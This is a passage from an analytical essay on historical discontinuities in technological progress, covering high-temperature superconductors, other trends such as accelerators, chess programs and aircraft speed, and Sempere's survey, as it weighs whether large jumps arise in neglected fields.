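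Competition brought a great deal of progress after 1945, but that progress was not smooth either. According to Grace, the best nuclear weapons were about five million times as effective as TNT by 1960. This was a further thousandfold gain in fifteen years, or nearly 60% a year, while two superpowers were spending heavily on the technology. There was plenty of room to improve because the first bombs had used so little of the energy in their material.

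## High-temperature superconductors

The last of the ten jumps, like the atomic bomb, depended on physics nobody had expected, but it cost almost nothing by comparison. Early in 1987, American researchers made a ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, that superconducts at 93 kelvin (−180 °C). The record had been about 23 kelvin until the previous year.

A superconductor is a material that loses all its electrical resistance below a certain temperature, called its critical temperature, so it can carry a current without wasting energy. Physicists measure this temperature in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero at −273 °C. A higher critical temperature makes cooling cheaper. Early superconductors needed liquid helium, at about 4 K, which is expensive and awkward to handle, but a material that superconducts above 77 K needs only liquid nitrogen.

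### The record and the supposed limit

The physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in mercury in 1911. The table lists some later records at normal pressure. The jumps of ten years or more are taken from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

| Material | Year | Critical temperature | Published jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1911 | 4.2 K | – |
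| Niobium nitride | 1941 | 16 K | 14 |
| Niobium-germanium compound | 1973 | 23.2 K | – |
| Lanthanum barium copper oxide | 1986 | 35 K | 26 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO) | 1987 | 93 K | 140 |
| Bismuth calcium strontium copper oxide | 1987 | 105 K | 10 |
| Mercury barium calcium copper oxide | 1993 | 133 K | – |
| The same oxide after a pressure treatment | 2026 | 151 K | – |

After 1973 the record stood still for 13 years, and many physicists thought that it could not go much above 30 K. The reason was a theory that John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, which physicists call BCS theory. In this theory, an electron moving through a metal pulls the nearby atoms slightly towards it, and the distortion attracts a second electron. The two electrons form a pair, and such pairs can travel through the crystal without resistance. If the attraction is weak, the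 critical temperature is:

critical temperature ≈ 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ)

where Θ is a temperature that depends on how fast the atoms vibrate, and λ is the strength of the attraction. With Θ at 300 K, a reasonable value for a metal, an attraction of 0.3 gives 12 K and an attraction of 0.4 gives 28 K. Physicists had reason to doubt that the attraction could be much stronger, because a very strong one can turn a metal into an insulator.

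The formula has no maximum at 30 K, so that limit came from what physicists thought plausible for real metals. In 1971 two theorists, Schneider and Stoll, calculated that hydrogen might superconduct at around 100 K if it were squeezed hard enough to become a metal. Hydrogen atoms are very light, so they vibrate fast and Θ is high.

### Who was looking before 1986

A higher critical temperature had been a recognised goal for decades. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) calls it the main driving force behind research on superconductors since 1911. Ching-Wu Chu, a co-author, has spent much of his career pursuing this goal, so the paper may overstate its importance. But others were certainly trying to reach it. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) recall numerous earlier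 reports of high critical temperatures that nobody could reproduce.

Nobody seems to have counted the research groups involved. Most of the record holders had been metals or compounds of metals, especially niobium, so most researchers looked among those materials.

The best guide to funding for superconductor research before high-temperature superconductors were discovered in 1986 is an American figure from just after the discovery. *The U.S. Response to High-Temperature Superconductivity*, a chapter of a 1990 report to Congress, puts federal spending on low-temperature superconductors at $40 million in the 1987 financial year. Spending before the discovery may have been somewhat higher, because agencies cut some of this work to pay for research on the new ceramics. The US armed forces had supported superconductivity research since the late 1940s but had finished or scaled back most of their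 programmes before 1986.

Much of the money for superconductors went to applications such as magnets for particle accelerators, which did not need the highest critical temperature. *High-Temperature Superconductivity in Perspective* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1990) explains that engineers preferred materials that were easy to handle and manufacture. The most widely used superconductor, an alloy of niobium and titanium, works only below about 10 K, less than half the record at the time. A high critical temperature was therefore a goal for physicists, but for most funders it was only one of several desirable features.

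A few researchers had tried oxides, which are compounds of metals with oxygen. In 1973 one group found an oxide of lithium and titanium that superconducted at 13 K, but it was difficult to prepare and attracted little interest. In 1975 another group found that an oxide of barium, lead and bismuth superconducted at the same temperature. It was easy to make, and laboratories in the United States and Japan took it up. They tried to raise its critical temperature by changing the proportions of lead and bismuth, but the material turned into an insulator.

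Hardly anybody was working on the copper oxides that later broke the record. Barth and Marx, in *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors* (2006), counted about 65,000 articles and patents on a large family of these compounds, which includes the record holders of 1986 and early 1987. Only 25 of the articles and patents dated from before 1986.

### Two researchers in Zurich

Alex Müller and Georg Bednorz worked at IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, where scientists had been studying insulating oxides for more than twenty years. Müller had begun working on superconductivity in 1978, during a long stay at another IBM laboratory. Bednorz had grown crystals for a colleague who wanted to raise the temperature at which strontium titanate, an oxide, superconducts. They raised it from 0.3 K to 1.2 K but could not get it any higher.

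In 1983 Müller asked Bednorz to help look for better superconductors among the oxides, and Bednorz agreed at once. The record temperature for superconductivity had not risen for a long time, and this had convinced them that metallic compounds were no longer worth pursuing.

Müller and Bednorz looked for superconductivity in oxides where atoms of nickel or copper distort the arrangement of the oxygen atoms around them. They hoped that an electron moving through such an oxide would drag the distortion along with it. The electrons would then interact strongly with the crystal, which, according to BCS theory, raises the critical temperature.

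Bednorz and Müller started with an oxide of lanthanum and nickel. For two years they replaced some of its atoms with others and found no superconductivity. For much of that time they had to share another group's equipment and take their measurements late in the evening. By 1985 Bednorz was wondering whether what they were looking for existed.

Late in 1985 Bednorz read an article by three French chemists, Michel, Er-Rakho and Raveau, about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper, which interested them as a catalyst. He made a series of similar samples in a day, but a visit from IBM's director of research and a long holiday delayed the measurements. In January 1986 he cooled one of the samples, and at 11 K its resistance suddenly fell by half. Within two weeks he and Müller had adjusted the recipe so that the drop began at 35 K.

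They were also lucky. The compound they meant to copy does not superconduct, but Bednorz's way of mixing the ingredients also produced a second compound, with its atoms in layers, that does.

Their paper's title began with "Possible" because they still had to show that the material pushed out magnetic fields, as a true superconductor does. Their new instrument for this was not ready until September.

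### From 35 K to 93 K

Bednorz and Müller's audiences were sceptical at first. At the end of November 1986, Bednorz and Müller read in a Japanese newspaper that Shoji Tanaka's group at the University of Tokyo had confirmed their result. Chu, at the University of Houston, wrote that he was convinced too. In Zurich, Bednorz and Müller had replaced the barium with strontium and were getting transition temperatures approaching 40 K. Europhysics News (1988) describes attempts to reproduce their work in China, Japan, the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

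Chu found that squeezing the material raised its critical temperature to almost 50 K. Yttrium atoms are smaller than lanthanum atoms, so replacing lanthanum with yttrium would also bring neighbouring atoms closer together and might raise the critical temperature without the pressure. Early in 1987, Chu, Maw-Kuen Wu of the University of Alabama in Huntsville and their colleagues reached 92 K with an yttrium sample that contained a mixture of compounds. According to Bednorz and Müller, dozens of groups repeated the experiment, and it took only a few days to identify YBCO as the compound responsible.

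The number of groups looking for superconductivity in copper oxides just before this jump is harder to establish. Groups in Zurich, Tokyo and Houston had working samples by the end of 1986, and others were trying. Dozens of laboratories could repeat the yttrium experiment so quickly that many of them probably had furnaces and ingredients ready. A reasonable guess is that between ten and forty groups were searching when the record jumped, compared with perhaps one a year earlier.

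Most of the money for high-temperature superconductors came after the jump. The US government spent $45 million on them in the 1987 financial year, which ran until September, and about $129 million in 1989. President Reagan announced his plan for the field in July 1987, several months after the jump. In 1988, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, American companies spent about $73 million of their own and Japanese companies about $107 million.

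The office also estimated how many people worked full-time on these materials in 1989. Its figures for nine countries add up to about 6,400, including 2,000 in the Soviet Union, 1,200 in Japan and 1,000 each in the United States and China. Barth and Marx found that publications on the copper oxides peaked at about the same time. The total of 65,000 publications averages more than 3,000 a year from 1986 onwards.

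### How large the two steps were

AI Impacts treated progress up to 1986 as a straight line. Between 1911 and 1973 the record rose by about 0.306 K a year, so the size of the Zurich discovery is:

(35 − 23.2) ÷ 0.306 − 13 ≈ 26 years

With that discovery included, the average rises to 0.41 K a year. YBCO then gives:

(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

Grace counts only the second jump as robust. She thinks the Zurich material's 35 K was not radically above the trend, and the material surprised people because of what theory had led them to expect.

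A straight line seems a better choice here than growth at a constant percentage, which would have made the yearly gains larger over time. The record rose by 0.39 K a year between 1911 and 1941 but by only 0.23 K a year between 1941 and 1973. If critical temperatures had been growing by a constant percentage, the Zurich discovery would have been only two years ahead of the trend and YBCO 34 years ahead.

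The order of the discoveries also affects the figures. If nobody had found the 35 K material and YBCO had still appeared in 1987, YBCO would have counted as about 214 years of progress. Later in 1987 a bismuth compound raised the record by another 12 K, almost exactly as much as the Zurich discovery had. That increase counts as only 10 years of progress because the average rate by then included YBCO's jump.

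### Records since 1987

AI Impacts puts the rate of progress after 1986 at 5.7 K a year, about 14 times the earlier rate. This seems to include hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at about 203 K but only under enormous pressure. At normal pressure, the record rose by an average of 2.9 K a year from 1986 to 2026, with a rise of 98 K in the first seven years and then no change for more than three decades.

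In 2026 Deng and colleagues raised the ambient-pressure record from 133 K to 151 K. They took crystals of the 1993 record holder about a tenth of a millimetre across, squeezed them at 100,000 to 300,000 atmospheres, cooled them to 4.2 K and released the pressure quickly. The crystals kept most of the improvement gained under pressure, but lost some of it when they warmed to room temperature. A gain of 18 K after 33 years is not a discontinuity on any of these trends.

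Materials under high pressure have superconducted at much higher temperatures. The 1993 compound reached 164 K under pressure in 1994, and a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen reached 260 K in 2019. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System at High-pressure Conditions* (2025) describes a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen that superconducts at about 298 K (25 °C), but only at pressures of around two million atmospheres, which makes it unusable in power lines.

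A long plateau in the record temperature at normal pressure doesn't establish that few people were trying to raise it. The record was flat from 1973 to 1986, when few people were working on oxides, and also after 1993, when thousands had tried. Interest in copper oxides did decline, and by 2006 researchers were publishing 70 to 80% fewer papers on them than at the peak, but that was still far more than before 1986.

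### Whether the 1986 discovery came from neglect

In 1983, the search for higher critical temperatures was a small field but not a neglected one. Researchers in several countries had been trying to raise this metric for decades. The $40 million is only a rough upper limit on what the US government spent on the search, since most of that money probably had other purposes.

Copper oxides were almost completely neglected as superconductors, and the discovery was extremely cheap. Two people worked on it for about two and a half years. If each of them cost IBM $100,000 a year, the total was half a million dollars, or a little over 1% of what the US government spent on low-temperature superconductors in a single year. This leaves out the cost of IBM's earlier research on oxides, which was essential. Bussmann-Holder and Müller say in *The route to high temperature superconductivity in transition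 metal oxides* (2010) that the discovery was possible only because the Zurich laboratory had built up an intimate knowledge of these crystals over decades.

The jump came largely from outside the effort to raise the record temperature for superconductivity. Bednorz describes himself as somebody with a background in oxides who was not directly involved in that effort. He and Müller had some experience with superconductors, but they used a class of materials that had never produced a record-holding superconductor.

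Others could have made the discovery earlier. Chemists in Bordeaux in 1973 and in the Soviet Union in 1979 had studied layered copper oxides, also as possible catalysts. A physicist who cooled these materials with liquid helium might have found a new superconductor among them. We would expect such missed chances if large jumps come in measures that few people are trying to improve.

Magnesium boride is a more complicated case. This simple compound superconducts at almost 40 K, above both the Zurich material's temperature and the supposed limit, although it seems to be a fairly conventional superconductor. According to Barth and Marx, chemists had known the compound for about half a century before its superconductivity was discovered in 2001, largely by chance. Physicists looking for better metallic superconductors in the 1970s had missed it, and so had the much larger number of researchers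 in the field in the 1990s. By then 40 K was no longer a record, so fewer people had a reason to look. But there are also so many possible compounds that even a field with many researchers can leave good ones untested.

### Whether competition made the 1987 jump

The second step looks like a clear counterexample. At least ten groups were probably trying to raise the critical temperature, and the record still rose more in that one step than in the previous 75 years. The jump also came from inside the new field. Chu was an established superconductivity researcher, and he and Wu were changing one ingredient of a known recipe, as Bednorz and Müller had just done with strontium. The experiment needed little more than a furnace, some powders and a way to cool and measure the result, so existing laboratory budgets could cover it.

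However, the field had been crowded for only a few months. The rate AI Impacts used for comparison, 0.41 K a year, reflects the earlier search among metals, not the pace of the later work on copper oxides. The jump would be much stronger evidence against the neglect claim if dozens of groups had studied copper oxides for twenty years before one of them found YBCO.

The two steps make more sense as one episode. So few people had looked at copper oxides that the record was at least 70 K below what an ordinary laboratory could have reached. Two researchers raised the record by the first 12 K. Many others then competed to raise it further, so the rest of the gain came within about a year of the first measurement. The smaller steps of the next six years, and the plateau after that, also fit Christiano's idea that a crowd soon uses up the easy gains.

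Even so, competition could have broken the 1987 jump into smaller jumps. YBCO superconducts at only about 55 K if it contains less oxygen. If somebody had happened to cool that version first, the record would have gone from 35 K to 55 K and then to 93 K. By AI Impacts' method, those steps would equal about 48 and 57 years of progress, making two moderate jumps instead of a large one. The physics of YBCO allowed a smaller step, whereas critical mass made a very weak atomic bomb impractical.

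Such a good material exists because of the underlying physics, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Commercialization* (1988) says that no one had anticipated superconductivity at 90 K. Nearly twenty years later, physicists still had no convincing theory of it. This gives some support to Rob Bensinger's argument that people cannot exploit physics they have not discovered, and the case may fall under Rohin Shah's exception for totally new physics. But researchers could find the material without a theory by trying copper oxides, and the equipment for that had existed for years.

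More work on oxides in the 1970s would therefore probably have changed the date of the jump more than its size. As soon as other laboratories believed a copper oxide could superconduct at 35 K, they would have started replacing its elements with others, and yttrium was an obvious one to try.

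## Trends that showed no large jump

Even if all ten jumps had come in neglected metrics, that would not show that neglect makes jumps more likely, because most smooth trends might be neglected too. Suppose ten of 100 trends jumped, and six of those ten were neglected. If 54 of the 90 smooth trends were also neglected, then 10% of both the neglected trends (six of 60) and the others (four of 40) jumped, so neglect made no difference. If only nine of the smooth trends were neglected, then 40% of the neglected trends jumped (six of 15), compared with about 5% of the others (four of 85).

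Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 12 contain a large, robust jump. The other 26 are useful for comparison, but they are a biased sample because AI Impacts relied on people's suggestions. People could think of a smooth trend if it involved a famous invention, such as penicillin, but they usually thought of an obscure trend only if it had a striking jump. The list therefore probably leaves out many trends that were both obscure and smooth, which would make neglect look more closely linked to jumps than it is.

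The table covers six of the 26. The jumps are AI Impacts' measurements, but the last column is only a rough judgement.

| Trend | Largest jump in years of earlier progress | Effort behind the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Particle accelerator energy | under 10 | A few laboratories, with very large budgets |
| Telecommunications bandwidth | under 10, or 27 on another curve | A large, competitive industry |
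| Strength of chess programs | 4 | Many programmers, mostly with little money |
| Official aircraft speed record | 19 | Air forces and manufacturers in several countries |
| American deaths from syphilis | under 10 | Drug makers, doctors and governments |
| Slowing of light | 37 | A few groups of physicists |

### Particle accelerators and telecommunications

Particle accelerators push charged particles to very high speeds, usually so that physicists can study their collisions. Higher energies can create heavier particles, so the builders of record machines were aiming almost directly at higher energy. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) reports no jump of more than ten years in the energy of a particle, the energy available in a collision, or the Lorentz factor, which measures how close a particle gets to the speed of light.

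Few organisations have ever been able to compete for the record in particle accelerator energy. The present holder, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, cost several billion dollars, and no other laboratory has a machine of similar energy. Yet the record has risen without a large jump, so having few competitors evidently isn't enough to produce one.

A large jump in accelerator energy would be almost impossible because the record has grown so fast. Ernest Lawrence's first cyclotron reached about 80,000 electronvolts in 1931, and the Large Hadron Collider now reaches about 6.8 trillion, which is growth of about 22% a year. To be a century ahead of this trend, a new machine would have to reach about 500 million times the energy of the last one. By contrast, AI Impacts' figures put the George Washington Bridge over a century ahead of its trend, though its span was not quite double the previous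 record.

Telecommunications had far more competitors. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) covers the bandwidth-distance product, the same broad measure on which the Atlantic telegraph made no jump. Optical fibre was the most likely candidate for a jump between 1840 and 2015. It was 27 years ahead of the earlier trend if that trend was exponential. AI Impacts preferred a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises, and no technology was more than ten years ahead of that curve.

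The double exponential fits the fibre data better, but the hyperbola also fit the ship-size data better, and AI Impacts still counted the *Great Eastern* as a jump of about 400 years. If it had treated fibre the same way, fibre would count as a moderate jump.

Even the estimate of 27 years of progress is probably too high, because the data leave out minor improvements to each technology. The best copper system of 1975 carried 274 million bits a second, with about a kilometre between the repeaters that renewed the signal. The first commercial fibre system carried 45 million bits a second, with up to ten kilometres between repeaters. Multiplying speed by distance gives 274 million for copper and 450 million for fibre, a gain of about 64%. That is about five years of progress at the 11% a year usual at the time. AI Impacts warned in 2023 that its page on telecommunications still contained errors,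 but thought its conclusion would probably stand.

Since 1956, the total bandwidth of cables across the Atlantic has also grown without a jump of ten years. It grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001, when new firms entered the industry and invested heavily, and then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suspects that the dot-com boom explains both. Long-haul networks still attract heavy investment, and Mauldin (2026), in *Connecting the AI Revolution*, says AI now adds to the demand for them.

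### Chess programs and aircraft speed

Chess programs improved smoothly on much less funding. Testers rate them on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. The most notable departure from the trend, in 2008, was equal to only four years of progress at the previous rate.

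Most of these programmers worked alone or in small teams, but there were many of them, and they were trying to improve exactly what the metric measures. This fits Rohin Shah's version of the neglect claim and suggests that such effort need not be expensive.

The series covers programs for ordinary computers, so it leaves out the most expensive chess project, IBM's Deep Blue. Deep Blue examined more than 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). But ratings rose by roughly 50 points a year, so to count as even a moderate jump, Deep Blue would have needed a lead of about 500 points over the best ordinary program, which seems unlikely.

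New methods have not opened a large gap between the best chess programs either. Adrien (2024) gives ratings of 3,582 for LC0, which relies on a neural network, and 3,586 for Stockfish, which relies mainly on searching huge numbers of positions. Progress in image recognition, the other AI trend that AI Impacts examined, was also smooth.

Governments and manufacturers spent far more on fast aircraft, yet the speed record did jump once. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, reached 1,132 miles an hour, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts 19 years ahead of the trend. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, an American fighter had set a record the year before that was more than 300 miles an hour slower. The record had risen by an average of 16 miles an hour a year since 1903.

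Neglect does not explain this jump well, because several countries were racing to build supersonic aircraft. The rules for the official record explain more of it, because they counted only aircraft that took off under their own power. An American rocket plane, the Bell X-1A, had already passed 1,600 miles an hour in 1953, but a bomber had carried it into the air. Engineers therefore knew how to fly much faster than the official record. The record then rose by an average of 129 miles an hour a year until 1965.

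### Syphilis treatment and slow light

Penicillin treats syphilis, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015, or in the number of cases between 1941 and 2008. Grace notes that deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using penicillin widely. Doctors already had a fairly effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", and penicillin does not seem to have worked much better in patients who took it. Its main advantage was being far less unpleasant than earlier treatments, which had included mercury and deliberate infection with malaria.

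Many doctors, drug makers and health officials were trying to control syphilis, and in 1938 Congress voted money specifically for fighting venereal disease. But few people worked on penicillin in the ten years after Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928. Like the Atlantic cable, it was a neglected method for solving a problem that many people were working on. Penicillin produced no similar jump, apparently because an older drug was already fairly effective against syphilis.

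A national death rate falls only as thousands of doctors change what they prescribe, whereas one bridge can nearly double the record for longest span on the day it opens. Deaths from syphilis would probably have fallen fairly smoothly even if few people had been working on treatments, so the smooth trend is weak evidence that effort prevents jumps.

Slow light is the only one of the six that is a small scientific field. Physicists can slow a pulse of light by sending it through a specially prepared material, and the group index is the factor by which it slows. The record group index rose from 165 to 3,000 in 1995. In 1999 it reached 17.6 million in a cloud of atoms close to absolute zero. At that index, light travels at about 17 metres a second.

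AI Impacts counts these two advances as 22 and 37 years of progress. The second figure is so low because the index had already been growing by about 24% a year since the early 1960s:

ln(17,600,000 ÷ 3,000) ÷ ln(1.24) − 4 ≈ 36 years

A straight line through the same earlier points would make the 1999 advance worth almost 200,000 years. There are too few points to trust either curve much, which is also why Grace did not count either advance as robust. AI Impacts also suspected a large jump in 1994 in a related measure, the time by which a material delays a pulse, but its data were too poor to tell.

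Only a few groups were working on slow light, so if the neglect claim is true, we would expect jumps there, and the record did rise nearly 6,000-fold in one step. But small fields produce few measurements, and a jump cannot pass the robustness test without a clear earlier trend, so the test probably excludes more jumps from neglected fields than from crowded ones. This biases the evidence against the neglect claim, whereas relying on suggestions biases it in favor.

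The test also removed every large jump from three of the 26 trends: light intensity, book production and the height of the tallest building. Of these, light intensity probably best supports the claim that large jumps came in measures few people were trying to improve. In 1943 argon flashes, made by using explosives to send a shock wave through argon gas, put the record for the brightest artificial light about 1,000 years ahead of the previous trend. Light intensity had been growing by about half a per cent a year, and over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90% a year, mostly through lasers. Few people before 1943 can have been trying to make the brightest possible light for its own sake, since a lamp only has to be bright enough to see by.

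### The five moderate jumps

Grace names five other events that produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, according to AI Impacts' figures. The judgements about neglect are based on who was competing at the time.

| Event | Year | Metric | Years of earlier progress | Was the metric neglected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS *Warrior* | 1860 | Size of Royal Navy ships | 77 (tonnage) | No |
| Eiffel Tower | 1889 | Tallest freestanding structure then standing | 54 | Partly |
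| Fairey Delta 2 | 1956 | Official aircraft speed record | 19 | No |
| Metal pellets | 1957 | Altitude of man-made objects | 35 | Yes, as an aim |
| Burj Khalifa | 2009 | Tallest building | 90 | No |

Britain built the *Warrior* as part of its naval race with France. The Eiffel Tower is harder to classify. The Washington Monument had taken the all-time height record only five years earlier, so some people were interested in height, but few were paying for very tall structures. Governments had spent enormous sums on the rockets used for the pellets, but hardly anyone besides Fritz Zwicky was trying to send an object as far from the Earth as possible.

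The Burj Khalifa, in Dubai, is the most awkward case for the claim that large jumps came in measures few people were trying to improve. Developers had been competing openly for the tallest building, and the Burj Khalifa's developer kept its final height secret during construction. At 828 metres, it beat the previous record by 319 metres. The record had been rising by about 3.4 metres a year since 1908, so the jump would have counted as large if the building had been about 34 metres taller. Ship sizes and aircraft speeds were competitive too, so at least three of the five moderate jumps came in measures that people were working hard to improve.

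### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

Grace asked in 2020 what a more random sample of trends would look like. To find out, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of the histories of technologies, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. The list includes nuclear power, condoms and roller coasters.

Sempere read quickly about each of 50 technologies, usually on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Sempere called 12 of the actual or possible jumps big, which is 24% of the sample.

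These are impressions, and Sempere warned that somebody interested in jumps may see too many of them. He guessed that a closer study would confirm about a third of the big ones. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the project had examined eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three, so the guess may be about right. It would leave big jumps in four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, compared with the 32% of AI Impacts' trends that had a large, robust jump. The 8% and 32% are not directly comparable, because a whole technology such as aviation has many possible metrics.

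Sempere later brought up the survey in response to the debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Shah answered by going through the 12 big jumps one at a time. He accepted 24% as a reasonable estimate of the share of fields that have a big jump at some point in their history, but he thought that many of the 12 had come in areas where few people were trying to make progress.

| Shah's view of the jump | Technologies |
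|---|---|
| Few people had been trying to improve the metric | Printing, car production, aviation, a method of copying DNA |
| The metric was a by-product | Petroleum |
| It took a great deal of effort or money | Nuclear weapons, spaceflight, radar |
| A real jump is possible or likely, but he wanted more evidence | Rockets, aluminium |
| Progress was fast but came through frequent innovations | Radio |
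| Probably not a jump | Transistors |

To support his view of printing, Shah estimated that before the printing press, Europeans produced about 50,000 manuscripts a year, using about 25,000 person-years of labour. He presumed that far less work went into finding a better way to copy books. So a large industry can still neglect its own methods, just as most people in the translation business today translate rather than improve translation software. Shah's estimates cover only the copying itself, and the amount of effort that went into improving the process is a guess.

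AI Impacts' own data on printing are less clear. The number of books produced in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43, but the jump that came with the press was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. The price of books fell sharply after the press, but it had apparently fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment.

Shah assumed that hardly anybody had been trying to speed up car production before Henry Ford, because cars had only just become commercially viable. This seems doubtful, since the United States had more than 200 car makers by 1908, five years before Ford's moving assembly line, and many of them must have wanted to build cars faster. Shah may still be right that few had tried for long, but he offered no evidence about what these car makers were doing.

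Radar improved very quickly during the Second World War, when governments were funding many projects at once. Shah thought this was consistent with gradual progress, since more effort had produced more progress, though he said he would need more details. But his reply makes it harder to test the claim that large jumps come in neglected fields, because few jumps could count against it if those in well-funded fields are explained by the funding. A fairer test would be to check whether radar's performance rose in many small steps as funding arrived, but neither Sempere nor Shah gave the measurements needed to do this.

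Shah was probably right about transistors. The type that Sempere had in mind dates from 1959, and computing power per dollar kept improving at almost the same pace afterwards. Shah acknowledged that he knew very little about most of the other technologies on the list and had not read the Wikipedia pages for most of them. He also sympathized with the complaint that AI Impacts had made the radio trend look smooth by choosing a double exponential, a curve he would not have picked before seeing the data.

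Shah sorted only the technologies that had jumped, so his reply cannot show how many of the others were neglected. The 18 technologies that Sempere thought had probably never jumped include large industries, such as film, telephones and internal combustion engines, but also roller coasters, portable gas stoves and hearing aids, which far fewer people must have worked on.

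## How the ten jumps compare

The table below gives the answers to the five questions for each of the ten events. Columns two to four are about the people behind the old record, and the last two are about the jump.

| Event | Who was pushing the old record | What they spent on it | Was the metric their aim? | Where the jump came from | What the jump cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Nobody continuously | Very little | No | Inside royal tomb building | Unknown, but from a king's budget |
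| *Great Eastern* | Two navies, several shipping lines | A great deal | Mostly not | Inside | A large private investment |
| First telegraph cable | Several mail lines, two governments | Over $2.1 million a year | Yes, among others | Outside | Starting capital of about $1.7 million |
| Second telegraph cable | Mainly one promoter | Little for about six years | Yes | Inside telegraphy | Two more expeditions |
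| Paris Gun | Many weather observatories | Modest sums | No | Outside | Probably little, by wartime standards |
| Atlantic flight | A few liner companies | £150,000 a year from Britain alone | Partly | Outside | Little, once the bomber existed |
| George Washington Bridge | Several bridge builders | Tens of millions of dollars | Mostly not | Inside | At most $55 million |
| Nuclear weapons | Every major military power | Little on research, billions on production | Yes, among others | Outside | $1.83 billion |
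| Intercontinental missile | Two superpowers | Very large sums | Yes | Outside aviation | Over $1 billion a year in the US by 1957 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | A small field, then dozens of laboratories | At most about $40 million a year in the US | Yes | Inside | Ordinary laboratory budgets |

A measure is neglected, in the plain sense, when few people or organizations are working on it and little money is going into it. Only the Pyramid of Djoser clearly meets both conditions. The second cable comes closest of the other nine, because for about six years its promoter could not raise the money for another attempt. In most of the other cases, governments or whole industries were already trying to beat the old record.

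The claim does better under some looser readings of "neglected".

| Reading | Clearly fits | Partly fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people were pushing the old record | Djoser | Second cable, flight | 7 events |
| They were spending little on it | Djoser | Second cable, Paris Gun, nuclear weapons, superconductor | 5 events |
| The metric was a by-product | Djoser, *Great Eastern*, Paris Gun, bridge | Flight | 5 events |
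| The jump came from outside | First cable, Paris Gun, flight, nuclear weapons, missile | Djoser, superconductor | 3 events |
| Few people were working on the method that made the jump | Djoser, both cables, Paris Gun | Flight, nuclear weapons, missile, superconductor | 2 events |

Several of these judgements could reasonably go the other way. For example, nuclear weapons count as a partial fit for low spending only because governments spent far more on making chemical explosives than on improving them. If the Paris Gun is removed from the list because of the balloons that AI Impacts missed, each of the last three readings has one fewer clear case.

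An outside jump is weak evidence of neglect, because people can try hard to improve a record and still lose it to a method with more room for improvement.

The last reading fits eight of the ten events at least partly. It fails only for the *Great Eastern* and the bridge, whose builders used methods already common in their industries. But it is the easiest reading to satisfy, because nearly every new method has few people working on it at first.

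### How wide a field is

A commenter on the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a "field". Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. When a start-up beats the large software companies, one can likewise say that software was crowded but the start-up's particular problem was not. Anyone who already knows the winner can draw the boundary so that the winner's field looks empty, and then no jump could count against the claim. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar problem, "reference class tennis", in which people choose historical comparisons to get the result they want.

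Christiano replied by starting from the goal rather than the method. He would be surprised if a technology that few people were working on suddenly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. He accepted that this sometimes happens, but thought it accounted for a minority of progress.

His reason is that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. In an important area, people notice the new method and invest in it well before it catches up, so an observer sees two smooth curves that are about to cross. He thought cars replaced horses this way, after years when the available cars were poor.

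This reply makes the claim easier to test, because we can define the field by its goal before looking at which method won. The first cable, the atomic bomb and the missile then all count against the claim. Governments were spending heavily on faster mail, stronger bombardment and quicker delivery of weapons, and in each case a method outside the mainstream made an enormous jump. As Christiano expects, people invested in the missile and the bomb before they overtook the older methods, but the records still jumped.

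Christiano treats nuclear weapons as an exception because he thinks there were excellent arguments for expecting them to be different. More generally, he says exceptions occur when a technology is much better than its predecessors as soon as it is possible at all, for instance because it has a huge fixed cost that nobody can avoid by building a smaller version. The first cable and the missile also fit this description, since a cable carries no messages until it spans the whole distance, and a ballistic missile that is too slow falls short of its target. Christiano thinks such cases are rare, and three events in the whole history of 38 trends are consistent with that.

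According to AI Impacts, large, robust jumps account for 14% of the total progress in an average trend, or 16% if progress is measured in proportional terms. Among trends with at least one such jump, the share is 38%. Asked about algorithms, Christiano guessed that big jumps make up about 10% of proportional progress on problems people care about. That is surprisingly close to AI Impacts' average, though the two figures cover different things. AI Impacts also chose trends that looked likely to jump, so the share in ordinary trends is presumably lower. Christiano therefore seems right that jumps make up a minority of progress, even if several of the largest came from work toward goals that many people were pursuing.

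Another commenter suggested looking at all the attempts in a group, including the failures. If start-ups as a whole earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, investors would clearly be overlooking good investments. But if start-ups earned only 10%, the few big winners would mostly be making up for the losers. By this standard, the Atlantic cable looks less like an overlooked bargain, because three of the five attempts failed outright.

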